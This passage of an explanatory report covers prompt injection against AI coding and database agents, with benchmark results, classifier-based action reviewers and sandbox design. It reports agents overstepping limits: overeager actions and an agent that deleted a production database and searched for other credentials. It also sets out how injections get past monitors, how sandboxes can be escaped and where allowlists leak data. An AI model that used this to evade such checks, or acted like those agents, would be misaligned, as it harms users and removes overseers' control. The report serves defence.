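| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

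Repeated attempts raised the attacker's success rate every time, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an injection always works in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. A single attempt at a random scenario has a 10% chance of success, and a hundred attempts at that same scenario have the same chance of succeeding at least once. Real tests fall between this extreme and fully independent attempts.

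The 59% figure is therefore probably too high for an attacker who sends the same text to the same agent 1,000 times. It fits better when the attempts differ or target many companies with different setups. It could be too low for an attacker who learns from each failure.

The table also shows how quickly the models have improved, although the older and newer benchmarks aren't directly comparable. According to TechFeed, Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on it. The newer one has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios that involve coding, using tools and operating graphical interfaces.

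A single model's results can vary widely with the kind of work it does. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, whereas the 17.8% rate was measured when the model operated software through a graphical interface. In that setting, extra safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Models have since become much better at resisting attacks in browsers, long a weak point. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

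Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. But Opus 5.5 was more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. It refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

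### Why did most attacks succeed in a test with real tools?

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), a university team in China, found far higher success rates in a test focused on permission misuse. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, they argue that earlier tests revealed little about agents that manage servers or databases because those tests used simplified tools, such as a made-up file store. They built their test system, GrantBox, from ten real MCP servers, with 122 tools for cloud infrastructure, email, files and other services.

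A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests for the agent, which needed between five and six tools on average. It also wrote 50 malicious requests and gave each a plausible reason. GrantBox planted the malicious requests in material the agent would read during its work. It tested each of four models on 500 combinations of ordinary and malicious requests in each of two ways of working. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded when the agent chose each tool after seeing the previous result, and 79.05% succeeded when it wrote a complete plan first. The overall average was 84.80%.

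With planning, the attack success rate fell from 90.2% to 71.2% for GPT-5 and from 94.6% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, probably because the agent had a list of steps to compare with the planted request. But the rate rose slightly for DeepSeek-v3, from 85.8% to 87.8%, so planning is not a dependable defence. It also makes an agent less flexible when something unexpected happens.

Zhang and colleagues saw models sometimes ask for confirmation when they noticed that an action could not be undone, especially when they had planned first. Even so, attacks meant to destroy data succeeded at least 72% of the time for every model in both ways of working.

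GrantBox tested models with no added defences. It included no Claude model, and its newest models date from late 2025. The short paper doesn't explain what counted as a successful attack, and it is easier to make a model attempt a deletion than complete one. The 84.80% is best read as a result for older, unprotected models facing requests written to sound reasonable. It is consistent with the low rates for Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test, and it shows how much the success rate depends on the model and the attacks.

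Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to establish this, and their ranking changed when the models planned first. In more recent results, however, newer and more capable Claude models have usually resisted injection better than older ones.

### How well do people catch dangerous actions?

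Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in March. That rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and OpenAI presents that as a sign that it works well. Reviewers are better judged by how often they stop the rare dangerous request.

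There is some evidence that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, but they still suggest that users read plans before answering.

To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check,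 on the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer after the automatic check would have helped very little in this experiment. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the check had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that the check missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise, so multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate how often commands get past both.

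The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions grew longer, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who saw more prompts may also have been those who worked faster and read less, which could account for part of the decline.

The experiment can't show how often an engineer would approve a command that threatened their own company's database. The testers had no data to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, both of which would make them less careful than people at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier. In ordinary work, dangerous commands are rarer and often look more like the routine ones around them.

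The comparison between people and the automatic check is more convincing than either rate alone, because both judged the same commands. It also supports the narrower conclusion that people who approve one harmless request after another can miss an obviously harmful one. Most developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they take extra care over requests to write or delete, but the testers' results make it doubtful that they keep doing so through a long session.

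Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

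This avoids the artificial setting, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Users chose whether to use manual approval, and those who did may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they would mislead if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

### How does Claude Code's auto mode work?

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with two automatic defences, one for what the agent reads and one for what it does. Anthropic explains the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026).

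A scanner first examines what each tool returns, such as a web page, a file or the output of a command. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the scanner still passes it to the model but adds a warning to be suspicious and return to what the user asked for.

Claude Code reviews only some of the actions the model requests. It lets the model read and search files without review. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes elsewhere on the disk go to a classifier, a separate model call that allows or blocks each action.

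The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding, which removes most of the false alarms. Reasoning takes time and costs money, so it is used only for the few actions that the first stage flags.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs so that planted text can't influence the classifier directly, and removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad decision. If an agent follows an instruction in a file to send the project's passwords to an unknown website, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the tool call that would send the passwords, which the user never requested. Without the tool outputs,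 the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a server, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it.

The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, because an action can be dangerous even if it relates to the user's task. For example, a request to tidy up old code branches doesn't authorise deleting a whole group of them from a shared server. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and disabling logs. One covers searching for other credentials after a login failure, much as the PocketOS agent did.

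Claude Code applies a user's saved allow rules before it consults the classifier, so commands that match a rule run without review. Auto mode therefore suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, such as those for shells, interpreters and a package manager's run command. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules can't be complete. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply, and the broad ones return when the user leaves auto mode.

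When the classifier blocks an action, it sends its reason back to the agent, which can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user, as in a CI workflow, it ends the run.

### How often is auto mode wrong?

Anthropic tested the March version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to help but gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

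The second stage reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. With the first stage alone, the classifier would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, about 21 times as many as with both stages, but missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions and 1.8% of the attempts to send data out. Anthropic chose fewer interruptions, which has some safety value if frequent interruptions would push users into bypass mode.

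The 17% figure comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Still, an agent really attempted these actions, so they are more informative than invented ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Changes to the classifier's instructions had either failed to fix this or caused worse problems elsewhere.

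None of the March tests measured prompt injection directly. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, expecting it to block a harmful action whatever the cause. Anthropic argues that the scanner and the classifier reinforce each other, because an attack has to get past the scanner, deceive the agent and then lead it to take an action that the classifier, which does not see the planted text, will accept. This is surely harder than getting past one defence, but how much harder depends on whether both fail on the same attacks. Willison's doubt about malicious instructions that resemble ordinary set-up notes applies to both.

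Later, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, worked with Anthropic for two weeks, inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Anthropic reports that, on a separate set of attacks it never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

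The miss rates of 17%, 11% in the testers' experiment and 7% suggest that the check lets through roughly one in ten of the dangerous actions that an agent attempts. Each rate comes from a different collection of actions, so the three don't show a trend. The check is much safer than bypass mode, but it protects much less well than removing the permission that makes the action possible.

To address the mistakes about consent, Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve even when the user seems to have agreed. The classifier now also checks whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything to it.

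Reports from customers are harder to interpret. Anthropic cites Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included a block, as evidence that the check is useful. That figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. At the March rate of false alarms, a session with only 26 ordinary tool calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### How does OpenAI's Auto-review compare?

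OpenAI released a similar check for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses it can reach, and it asks for approval to go beyond those limits. Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes who reviews an action and doesn't give Codex any new permissions.

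Most actions never reach the automatic reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and requested approval for the other 720. The reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it interrupted the user three times instead of 720.

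| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or that otherwise need approval |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages and tool calls | The same, plus tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of all tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
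| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out | 0.7% of artificial injections that run code or send data out |
| Response to repeated blocks | Returns to asking the user | Stops the current task |

The error rates in the table come from each company's own tests in spring 2026, so they don't show which check is better. For instance, OpenAI's overeager cases were artificial, while Anthropic's came from real sessions.

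OpenAI's reviewer sees tool results, which can help it work out where a detail came from but may include text that an attacker wrote. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see tool results, so it avoids that text but has less information. The Trajectory Labs test can't show which approach is safer, because the models differed as well as the checks.

OpenAI's most relevant figure for write and delete permissions is lower than the one in the table. The reviewer caught 99.3% of injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletion and data tampering, so it must have been even lower for those two kinds of attack alone. They say most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

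In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 69% less often with Auto-review than in Full Access mode, a much smaller effect than a 99.3% detection rate suggests. The two results come from different models and attacks, and possibly different versions of Auto-review. Auto-review also only judges actions that need approval, so some of the harmful actions may never have reached it. The gap is still a reason to prefer tests of a whole agent to tests of its automatic check alone.

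Trębacz and colleagues report that both people and automated tools found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox's limits when too many routine actions need review, and avoiding broad allow rules because they remove the boundary the reviewer is supposed to guard.

### When should a person still review an action?

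Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In one experiment, testers missed harmful prompts more than six times in seven, but they were answering a stream of mostly harmless ones. An engineer about to change a live database can consider one request on its own, find out which system it affects and check that a backup exists. Anthropic said in March that auto mode could make things worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully, though the approval rates suggest that few people do.

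Automatic checks can make this careful review more practical by handling routine requests. According to Anthropic's current documentation, rules that require Claude Code to ask before particular actions, or that deny them, still apply in auto mode. A team can therefore require a person's approval for the commands it normally uses to change production, and leave tests, searches and package installations to the classifier.

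## How can an agent's database access be limited?

A developer can limit an agent's database access by connecting the agent under a database role that lacks the rights an attacker would need. The database then rejects any query that needs those rights, whatever text led the agent to send it. An instruction in the prompt can't guarantee this, because the model may not follow it. A check in the program between the model and the database is more reliable than an instruction, but a flaw in that program can let a harmful query through.

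MCP servers have had such flaws, as TrendAI showed with a supposedly read-only server. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes one in Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, which still had 21,000 weekly npm downloads after Anthropic retired it. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a similar flaw in its own server for PostgreSQL. Planted text could get past the read-only check and run commands on the machine hosting the database, if the customer managed that machine. AWS has fixed the flaw. In another bulletin, AWS (2026) calls a dedicated role with minimal rights the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives.

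### A separate role for the agent

PostgreSQL gives a new role no rights to existing tables, so the developer adds only the rights the agent needs. Suppose a support agent should read tickets and add replies, in a system like the one in the Supabase demonstration. The database has a table of tickets, a table of messages and a private table of integration tokens. Three statements set up the role:

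```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON support_tickets, support_messages TO support_agent;
GRANT INSERT (ticket_id, body) ON support_messages TO support_agent;
```

The first statement creates an identity that can log in. The second lets it read two tables. The third lets it add messages but fill in only the ticket number and the text. Any other column, such as the author's name, takes its default value, so the agent can't make a reply look as if a particular employee wrote it. The role can't update or delete anything, and it has no rights to the token table.

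PostgreSQL's *GRANT* can limit reading, inserting and updating to specific columns, but not deleting, which always removes whole rows. Revoking access to a column has no effect if the agent still has the same right to the whole table, according to a copy of the PostgreSQL manual hosted by Crunchy Data. For example, an agent allowed to read the whole ticket table could still read customers' phone numbers after a developer revoked access to that column. The developer has to grant access to only the permitted columns instead. A query that asks for every column will then fail, so the agent must name the ones it wants.

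A role can also gain rights indirectly. If the developer makes it a member of another role, it can use that role's rights too. Some database functions run with the rights of their owner, so an agent that can call one may reach tables it can't access directly.

### The ticket attack against the new role

In the published attack, the planted text told the agent to read the token table and copy its contents into the attacker's ticket. The outcome depends on the role:

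| Step | Full rights | Read-only access to every table | `support_agent` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the attacker's ticket | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the token table | Allowed | Allowed | Permission denied |
| Add a message to the ticket | Allowed, with the tokens | Permission denied | Allowed, without the tokens |

With the new role, the attack fails at the second step. PostgreSQL returns "permission denied for table integration_tokens", and the model has no tokens to copy. The model may still post a strange reply, because it needs permission to add replies to do its job.

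Permission errors can lead developers to widen access, even when the error shows that the control is working. A developer should first check whether the refused operation is part of the agent's job. For example, some tables number their rows with a counter called a sequence, which requires a separate permission. If the message table has one and the agent's role lacks permission to use it, the agent's first reply will fail with a permission error. The developer should grant that permission, because the agent can't reply without it. An attempt to read the token table should stay refused and trigger an alert, because somebody may have planted instructions.

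Supabase's automatic web interface to the database, the Data API, adds a hint to this error with the exact statement that would grant the missing right. Supabase (2026) says an agent can use the hint to correct itself. This is useful when the agent needs the right. Shen and colleagues found that administrators granted excessive rights far less often when error messages gave such details. After a prompt injection, though, following the hint would give the agent access to the tokens. The support agent can't grant itself this right, because it neither owns the token table nor has permission to pass on rights to it, but a coding agent that also has an administrator's connection could.

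The Data API's defaults have also become stricter. Supabase used to give the service role and two other standard roles full rights to read and change each new table. Since 30 October 2026, new tables on existing projects need an explicit grant before the API can reach them, and new projects began getting the same default in May. Supabase says it made the change because agents and scripts now create tables without anyone reviewing them. Existing tables keep their old rights, so the change does not protect a token table created in 2025.

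### Other customers' tickets

The support agent can still read every customer's tickets. An attacker could therefore plant text telling the agent to copy another customer's conversation into the attacker's own ticket, and the database would allow both the read and the reply.

Row-level security can limit the agent to the tickets of the customer it is helping. Its rules, called policies, decide which rows each operation covers, as Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains. The agent needs one policy for reading and another for adding messages, because PostgreSQL blocks any operation that no policy allows. The policy for adding messages should also cover only the current customer's tickets, because otherwise a deceived agent could post a phishing message in another customer's ticket.

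To apply the policies, the database needs the identity of the customer the agent is acting for. The surrounding program should establish this identity before the model reads the ticket. If the program stores it in a database setting and the model can write any SQL, a prompt injection could make the model change the setting and read another customer's rows. A separate role for each customer avoids this, as does a signed log-in token that an API checks outside the agent's control. Supabase offers a second MCP server that works through the Data API, so that an application's own users can connect under their existing permissions.

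An agent that works for an employee can be given that employee's database rights. For example, Google's read-only SQL tool runs each query with the privileges of the signed-in database user, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*. This limits a support worker's agent to the data that worker can read, but an administrator's agent can still read everything the administrator can.

Limiting the agent to one customer doesn't suit every job. The developer in the demonstration wanted to see the latest tickets, which came from many customers. One solution is to let that agent read all the tickets but add nothing, and to have a separate agent write replies with access to only one customer. Another is to add a status column to the message table, with "draft" as the default, and leave that column out of the agent's insert permission. The agent can then write drafts but can't send them. If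 customers can't see drafts, stolen text can reach an attacker through the ticket only after an employee approves the draft.

A view is a simpler way to hide data. It is a saved query that programs can read like a table, such as a list of open tickets without names or phone numbers. The developer lets the agent read the view but not the table behind it. By default, though, PostgreSQL reads that table with the permissions of the view's owner. If the owner is exempt from row-level security, the view can show rows that the policies would have hidden from the agent. Recent versions have an option to use the reader's permissions instead. The developer should also grant only read access to the view, because changes made through a simple view can alter the table.

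### Fixed operations instead of free SQL

A developer can also stop the model from writing SQL. The support agent might have one tool that takes a ticket number and returns the conversation, and another that takes a ticket number and the text of a reply. A programmer writes the query behind each tool, and the model supplies only the values. No tool reads the token table, so a deceived model cannot request it. OWASP recommends narrow tools like these over open-ended ones.

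The model can still cause harm through the values it supplies. It could enter another customer's ticket number, so the program has to check that the ticket belongs to the current customer. The tools should also keep using a database role with narrow permissions, in case one of them has a flaw. In PostgreSQL, the developer can even let the agent's role run the two operations as stored functions without giving it direct access to any table.

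Fixed tools also make it easier to limit how fast an agent works. OWASP notes that a rate limit gives staff more time to notice misuse, though it doesn't prevent it. If the lookup tool returns at most 20 conversations an hour, copying 10,000 of them takes about three weeks. An agent that can write its own SQL could retrieve them all in one query.

Fixed operations suit the support agent because its job rarely changes. They are much less practical for a coding agent that has to investigate an unfamiliar fault, so many developers connect a general server such as Supabase's.

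### What does Supabase's server limit now?

Supabase's MCP server has three main restrictions. Read-only mode runs SQL as a read-only database user. According to Supabase, this mode also disables tools that make changes, including altering the schema, creating or pausing projects, deploying code and merging branches. Project scope limits the server to one project and removes account management tools. Tool groups let the developer choose among eight sets of tools, such as database, debugging and storage.

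Supabase recommends read-only mode and project scope, but neither is on by default. In the documentation from October 2026, the ready-made server address turns on every tool group except storage and sets no other limit. Storage is off to keep the number of tools down, which has little to do with security. Supabase also warns there that the server can reach all of the user's projects if the user doesn't select one. The sample configuration in the July 2025 documentation, quoted by Willison (2025), was safer because it was both read-only and limited to one project.

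The server can now also ask for confirmation before it runs destructive SQL. This works only if the user's agent program supports such requests, and some programs can answer them automatically. Supabase describes the feature as a guardrail that may miss destructive operations. It would probably not have interrupted the ticket attack, which read one table and added one row. The agent program's own approval prompt may not help either. In August 2026, a reply to the Cursor forum post *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review* confirmed that a recent change had stopped the prompt from showing the SQL the user was approving.

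In its September 2025 reply to the published attack, Supabase listed five planned improvements. Most have arrived in some form:

| Planned improvement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| MCP on self-hosted Supabase | Available, with fewer tools |
| "Production mode" to lock down risky behaviour around customer data | Absent from the changelog up to 8 October 2026 |
| Branches for safe experiments | Available on paid plans, still experimental |
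| A server that uses the Data API's permissions | Available as a separate package |
| Access tokens with limited permissions | Generally available since 6 October 2026 |

Supabase's new limited tokens are the biggest advance. Supabase (2026) wrote in August 2026 that a personal access token had until then been able to do anything its owner's account could, across every project. The limited tokens didn't work with the MCP server at first, but they do now. Tokens created in Supabase's dashboard are limited by default, although users can still create one with full access.

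A token's permissions apply to types of operation, not individual tables, so they can't let an agent read tickets while blocking it from reading the integration tokens. Some permissions also allow more than a developer might expect. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* shows that the permission to pause a project also allows deleting it. The MCP server has no tool for deleting projects, but an agent that obtains the token and can send web requests could call Supabase's API directly. Token permissions also don't limit a program that logs in with the database password.

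The MCP server has no setting for choosing a role like `support_agent`, so a developer who wants that protection has to connect the agent through another tool.

### Is read-only access enough?

A read-only role prevents an agent from changing or deleting records through the database, and it is much easier to set up than a list of rights for each table. It does not protect the database from deletion by other routes. The PocketOS agent deleted its database through the hosting company's API, so a read-only database role would not have stopped it.

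Read-only access also doesn't keep data secret. Supabase wrote in 2025 that prompt injection remained its main concern even in this mode. Its read-only mode runs as a database user that can read every table and is exempt from row-level security. A deceived agent could therefore still read the integration tokens and leak them through an email tool, a web request or a reply in a customer chat. A stolen token may also let the attacker make changes in another company's system.

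A read-only agent can also slow a database down. Timescale, a database company, notes that a read-only role shares computing resources with the database's other users. A badly written query can therefore delay customers' orders. Timescale suggests using a read replica, a separate copy that the database keeps up to date. This keeps the agent's queries from slowing the main database, but the replica contains the same confidential data.

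Read-only access is enough when the agent's database role can see nothing sensitive, or when everyone who can receive the agent's output is allowed to see all of the data. It is poorly suited to an agent that answers customers and can read every customer's records.

### Development branches and anonymised copies

An agent that works on a copy of the database can't damage or reveal live data unless it can also reach the live system. Supabase's branches are such copies. The server creates them from the project's migrations, which are the recorded changes to its database structure, so a new branch has the same tables but none of the customers' records. The developer fills it with invented data.

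An agent's ability to merge database branches into production needs a separate limit. Supabase's default tools include one for merging, so an agent can test a harmful schema change safely on a branch and then apply it to the live database. Merging requires write permission for production branches, which is separate from the permission for development branches. If the agent's token has only the development permission, the agent can build and test a change, but a person has to merge it.

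Some faults appear only with real data. For these, a developer can make an anonymised copy that replaces names, addresses and credentials. Support tickets are hard to anonymise because customers write personal details in the text. The copy can also contain instructions planted by an attacker. These will still influence an agent that reads them, although the copy should contain little worth stealing.

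Supabase has become more willing to let agents see live data. In May 2026, it told users not to connect the server to production. In September, it released ready-made prompts for agents that monitor live projects, according to its changelog (Supabase, 2026). By October, it advised connecting to production only when a task required evidence from there, with read-only mode, project scope, few tool groups and the narrowest possible query.

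The new advice is reasonable for monitoring, which can't be done on an empty copy. But many monitoring agents don't need access to customers' tables. A developer can turn off the database tools and enable the debugging tools, which can search a project's logs and fetch its performance warnings. Logs can still contain personal data and text from strangers.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

Backups limit the damage when the other controls fail, but not if the agent's credentials also let it delete them, as happened at PocketOS. It is safer to keep at least one copy in a different account, under a credential that isn't stored anywhere the agent can read. The job that saves the backups should be able to add new ones but not delete old ones.

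On Supabase, restoring a backup or changing the backup schedule requires a separate token permission, which an agent rarely needs. The developer should withhold that permission and also write access to project settings, which would let the agent delete the whole project.

A company's backups can expire before it notices that an attacker has changed its records. If it keeps seven daily backups and notices altered bank details after ten days, every backup contains the altered version. Keeping some weekly or monthly copies gives it an older version to compare. Even a quick recovery loses whatever customers entered after the last backup, which can be up to a day of entries if backups are daily.

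Companies also need to check that their backups exist and can be restored. In August 2026, Supabase fixed a fault that could silently skip the daily backup for every project due in the same ten-minute period. An affected customer who never checked might have discovered the missing backup only after an agent had deleted data.

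## How can an agent's shell, file and token access be limited?

The surest way to limit an agent's shell access is to give it no shell, and many jobs don't need one. For example, a model can sort GitHub issues by reading each one and returning a label from a fixed list, which ordinary code then checks and applies. If planted text manipulates the model's output, the issue gets the wrong label. OpenAI made a similar change in its Codex repository, replacing an agent with a model call that can't run commands.

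A job that examines code often needs only read access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a combination of Codex settings for automated jobs in which the agent can only read files and never asks for approval. Even then, a deceived agent could copy a password from the disk into its answer, so it shouldn't be able to read secrets if the answer will be public.

An agent that builds and tests software does need a shell. Its developer can still limit what the shell's commands reach.

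### How does a sandbox confine a command?

In a sandbox, the operating system restricts a command and every program the command starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.

A sandboxed command also can't reach the network directly. It has to go through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested domain against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. If the domain isn't on the list, the command normally has to wait for the user or the automatic check to decide.

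Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a deceived agent could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox, for example by adding a line to a file that the user's terminal runs on start-up. The next time the user opened a terminal, that line would run outside the sandbox with full network access.

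Some files inside the project folder also need protection. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's own settings, because a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions. Codex makes its settings folder read-only, along with the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its data.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file and web tools and local MCP servers run outside it, so a database server connected through local MCP keeps all its access. If a user hides a folder from sandboxed commands, Claude's file-reading tool can still open it unless a separate rule forbids that. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or similar enclosure to put everything behind one boundary.

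When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Normally the user or the automatic check has to approve the retry, but in bypass mode it runs without review. A saved allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a rule written to avoid prompts can let the command run outside the sandbox. Users can turn these retries off. If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code continues without one by default, but users can make it stop instead.

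### Which coding agents use a sandbox by default?

The main coding agents have different defaults. Google moved individual users from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI in June 2026, but business customers can keep using the older program, according to Google (2026). The table also uses Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* and *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

| Agent and date of documentation | Default | Writes inside the sandbox | Network inside the sandbox |
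|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 | On | Project and temporary folders | Off |
| Claude Code, October 2026 | Off | Project and temporary folders, plus any the user adds | Approved domains only |
| Antigravity CLI, September 2026 | Off | No changes to the user's own machine | No access to the local network |
| Gemini CLI, August 2026 | Off | Project folder (default macOS profile) | Open (default macOS profile) |

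Only Codex confines commands by default. Antigravity CLI instead asks the user before running a command, and Claude Code now uses its automatic check. If the user or the check wrongly allows a command, it runs with the user's full access.

A sandbox's default settings may not protect credentials. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile allows broad file reading and leaves the network open, so a prompt injection could get the agent to read a key and send it to an attacker. Gemini CLI offers stricter profiles. Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands read almost every file on the computer by default, including those that hold credentials, but its network limits make it harder to send those credentials out.

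OpenAI (2026) describes stricter rules for its own engineers, who can't turn off the Codex sandbox. The sandbox's network policy allows expected addresses, blocks a text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

A domain list works best when it is short and specific. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let stolen data be sent to an attacker's account there. By default, the proxy relies on the domain name the command supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so malicious code may be able to disguise where it is connecting.

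### What does a sandbox save, and what does it break?

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The company doesn't explain how it measured this, and its employees may not be typical users. But the figure is plausible, because more than 90% of actions in a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex use stayed inside the sandbox.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented. Anthropic's announcement said that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but its current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary". The later description is more accurate because many tools and commands can run outside the sandbox.

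The main cost is that some programs stop working. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. The documentation for Claude Code lists many such problems:

| What fails | Why | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Most database clients | They ignore the proxy and have no other route to the network | Run the command outside the sandbox |
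| Docker, which runs software in containers | It is incompatible with the sandbox | Run chosen Docker commands outside |
| Command-line tools for GitHub, Google Cloud and Terraform, on macOS | They may fail to verify encrypted connections | Run them outside |
| Programs that use a server on the same machine, on Linux | The sandbox has its own separate network | Run the command outside |
| Git over SSH, on macOS | It can't log in to the proxy | Connect over HTTPS |

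Several of these programs can reach databases, servers and cloud accounts. Terraform, for example, can create and delete a company's cloud infrastructure. Developers may therefore end up removing the sandbox from the commands that can do the most damage.

A command outside the sandbox runs with the user's full access. Docker's *compose* command follows instructions in a project file, so an agent allowed to run it outside the sandbox could first rewrite that file to change what the command does. It is safer to let only a single script run outside the sandbox and require approval each time, provided the user checks the script before approving it, since the agent may be able to edit that too. Another option is to put the agent, its tools and a test database in one virtual machine that has no production credentials.

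Users have also complained about Antigravity's sandbox. In the forum post *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, one user reported that the sandbox blocked everything on the project's list of files for Git to ignore, including its Python environment and software packages. The user worked around this by disabling the list. The blogger DeepakNess turned the sandbox off after it repeatedly asked for an administrator command. Two complaints don't show how common this is, but both users responded to an error by removing the restriction, much as server administrators do.

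A narrower exception can often fix the problem. If a command needs another folder or network access, Gemini CLI can request that access for a single run. In auto mode, Claude Code can list the network addresses a command needs, and the automatic check reviews them with the command. If the check approves them, the addresses stay open only while that command runs.

### Why are lists of permitted commands weak?

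Users can also control commands by name, with rules that allow or deny them.

| Rule | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allow one exact command | That command with the same arguments | A slightly different command triggers another prompt |
| Allow one function of a program | For example, listing pull requests with any options | Some options may do more than the user expects |
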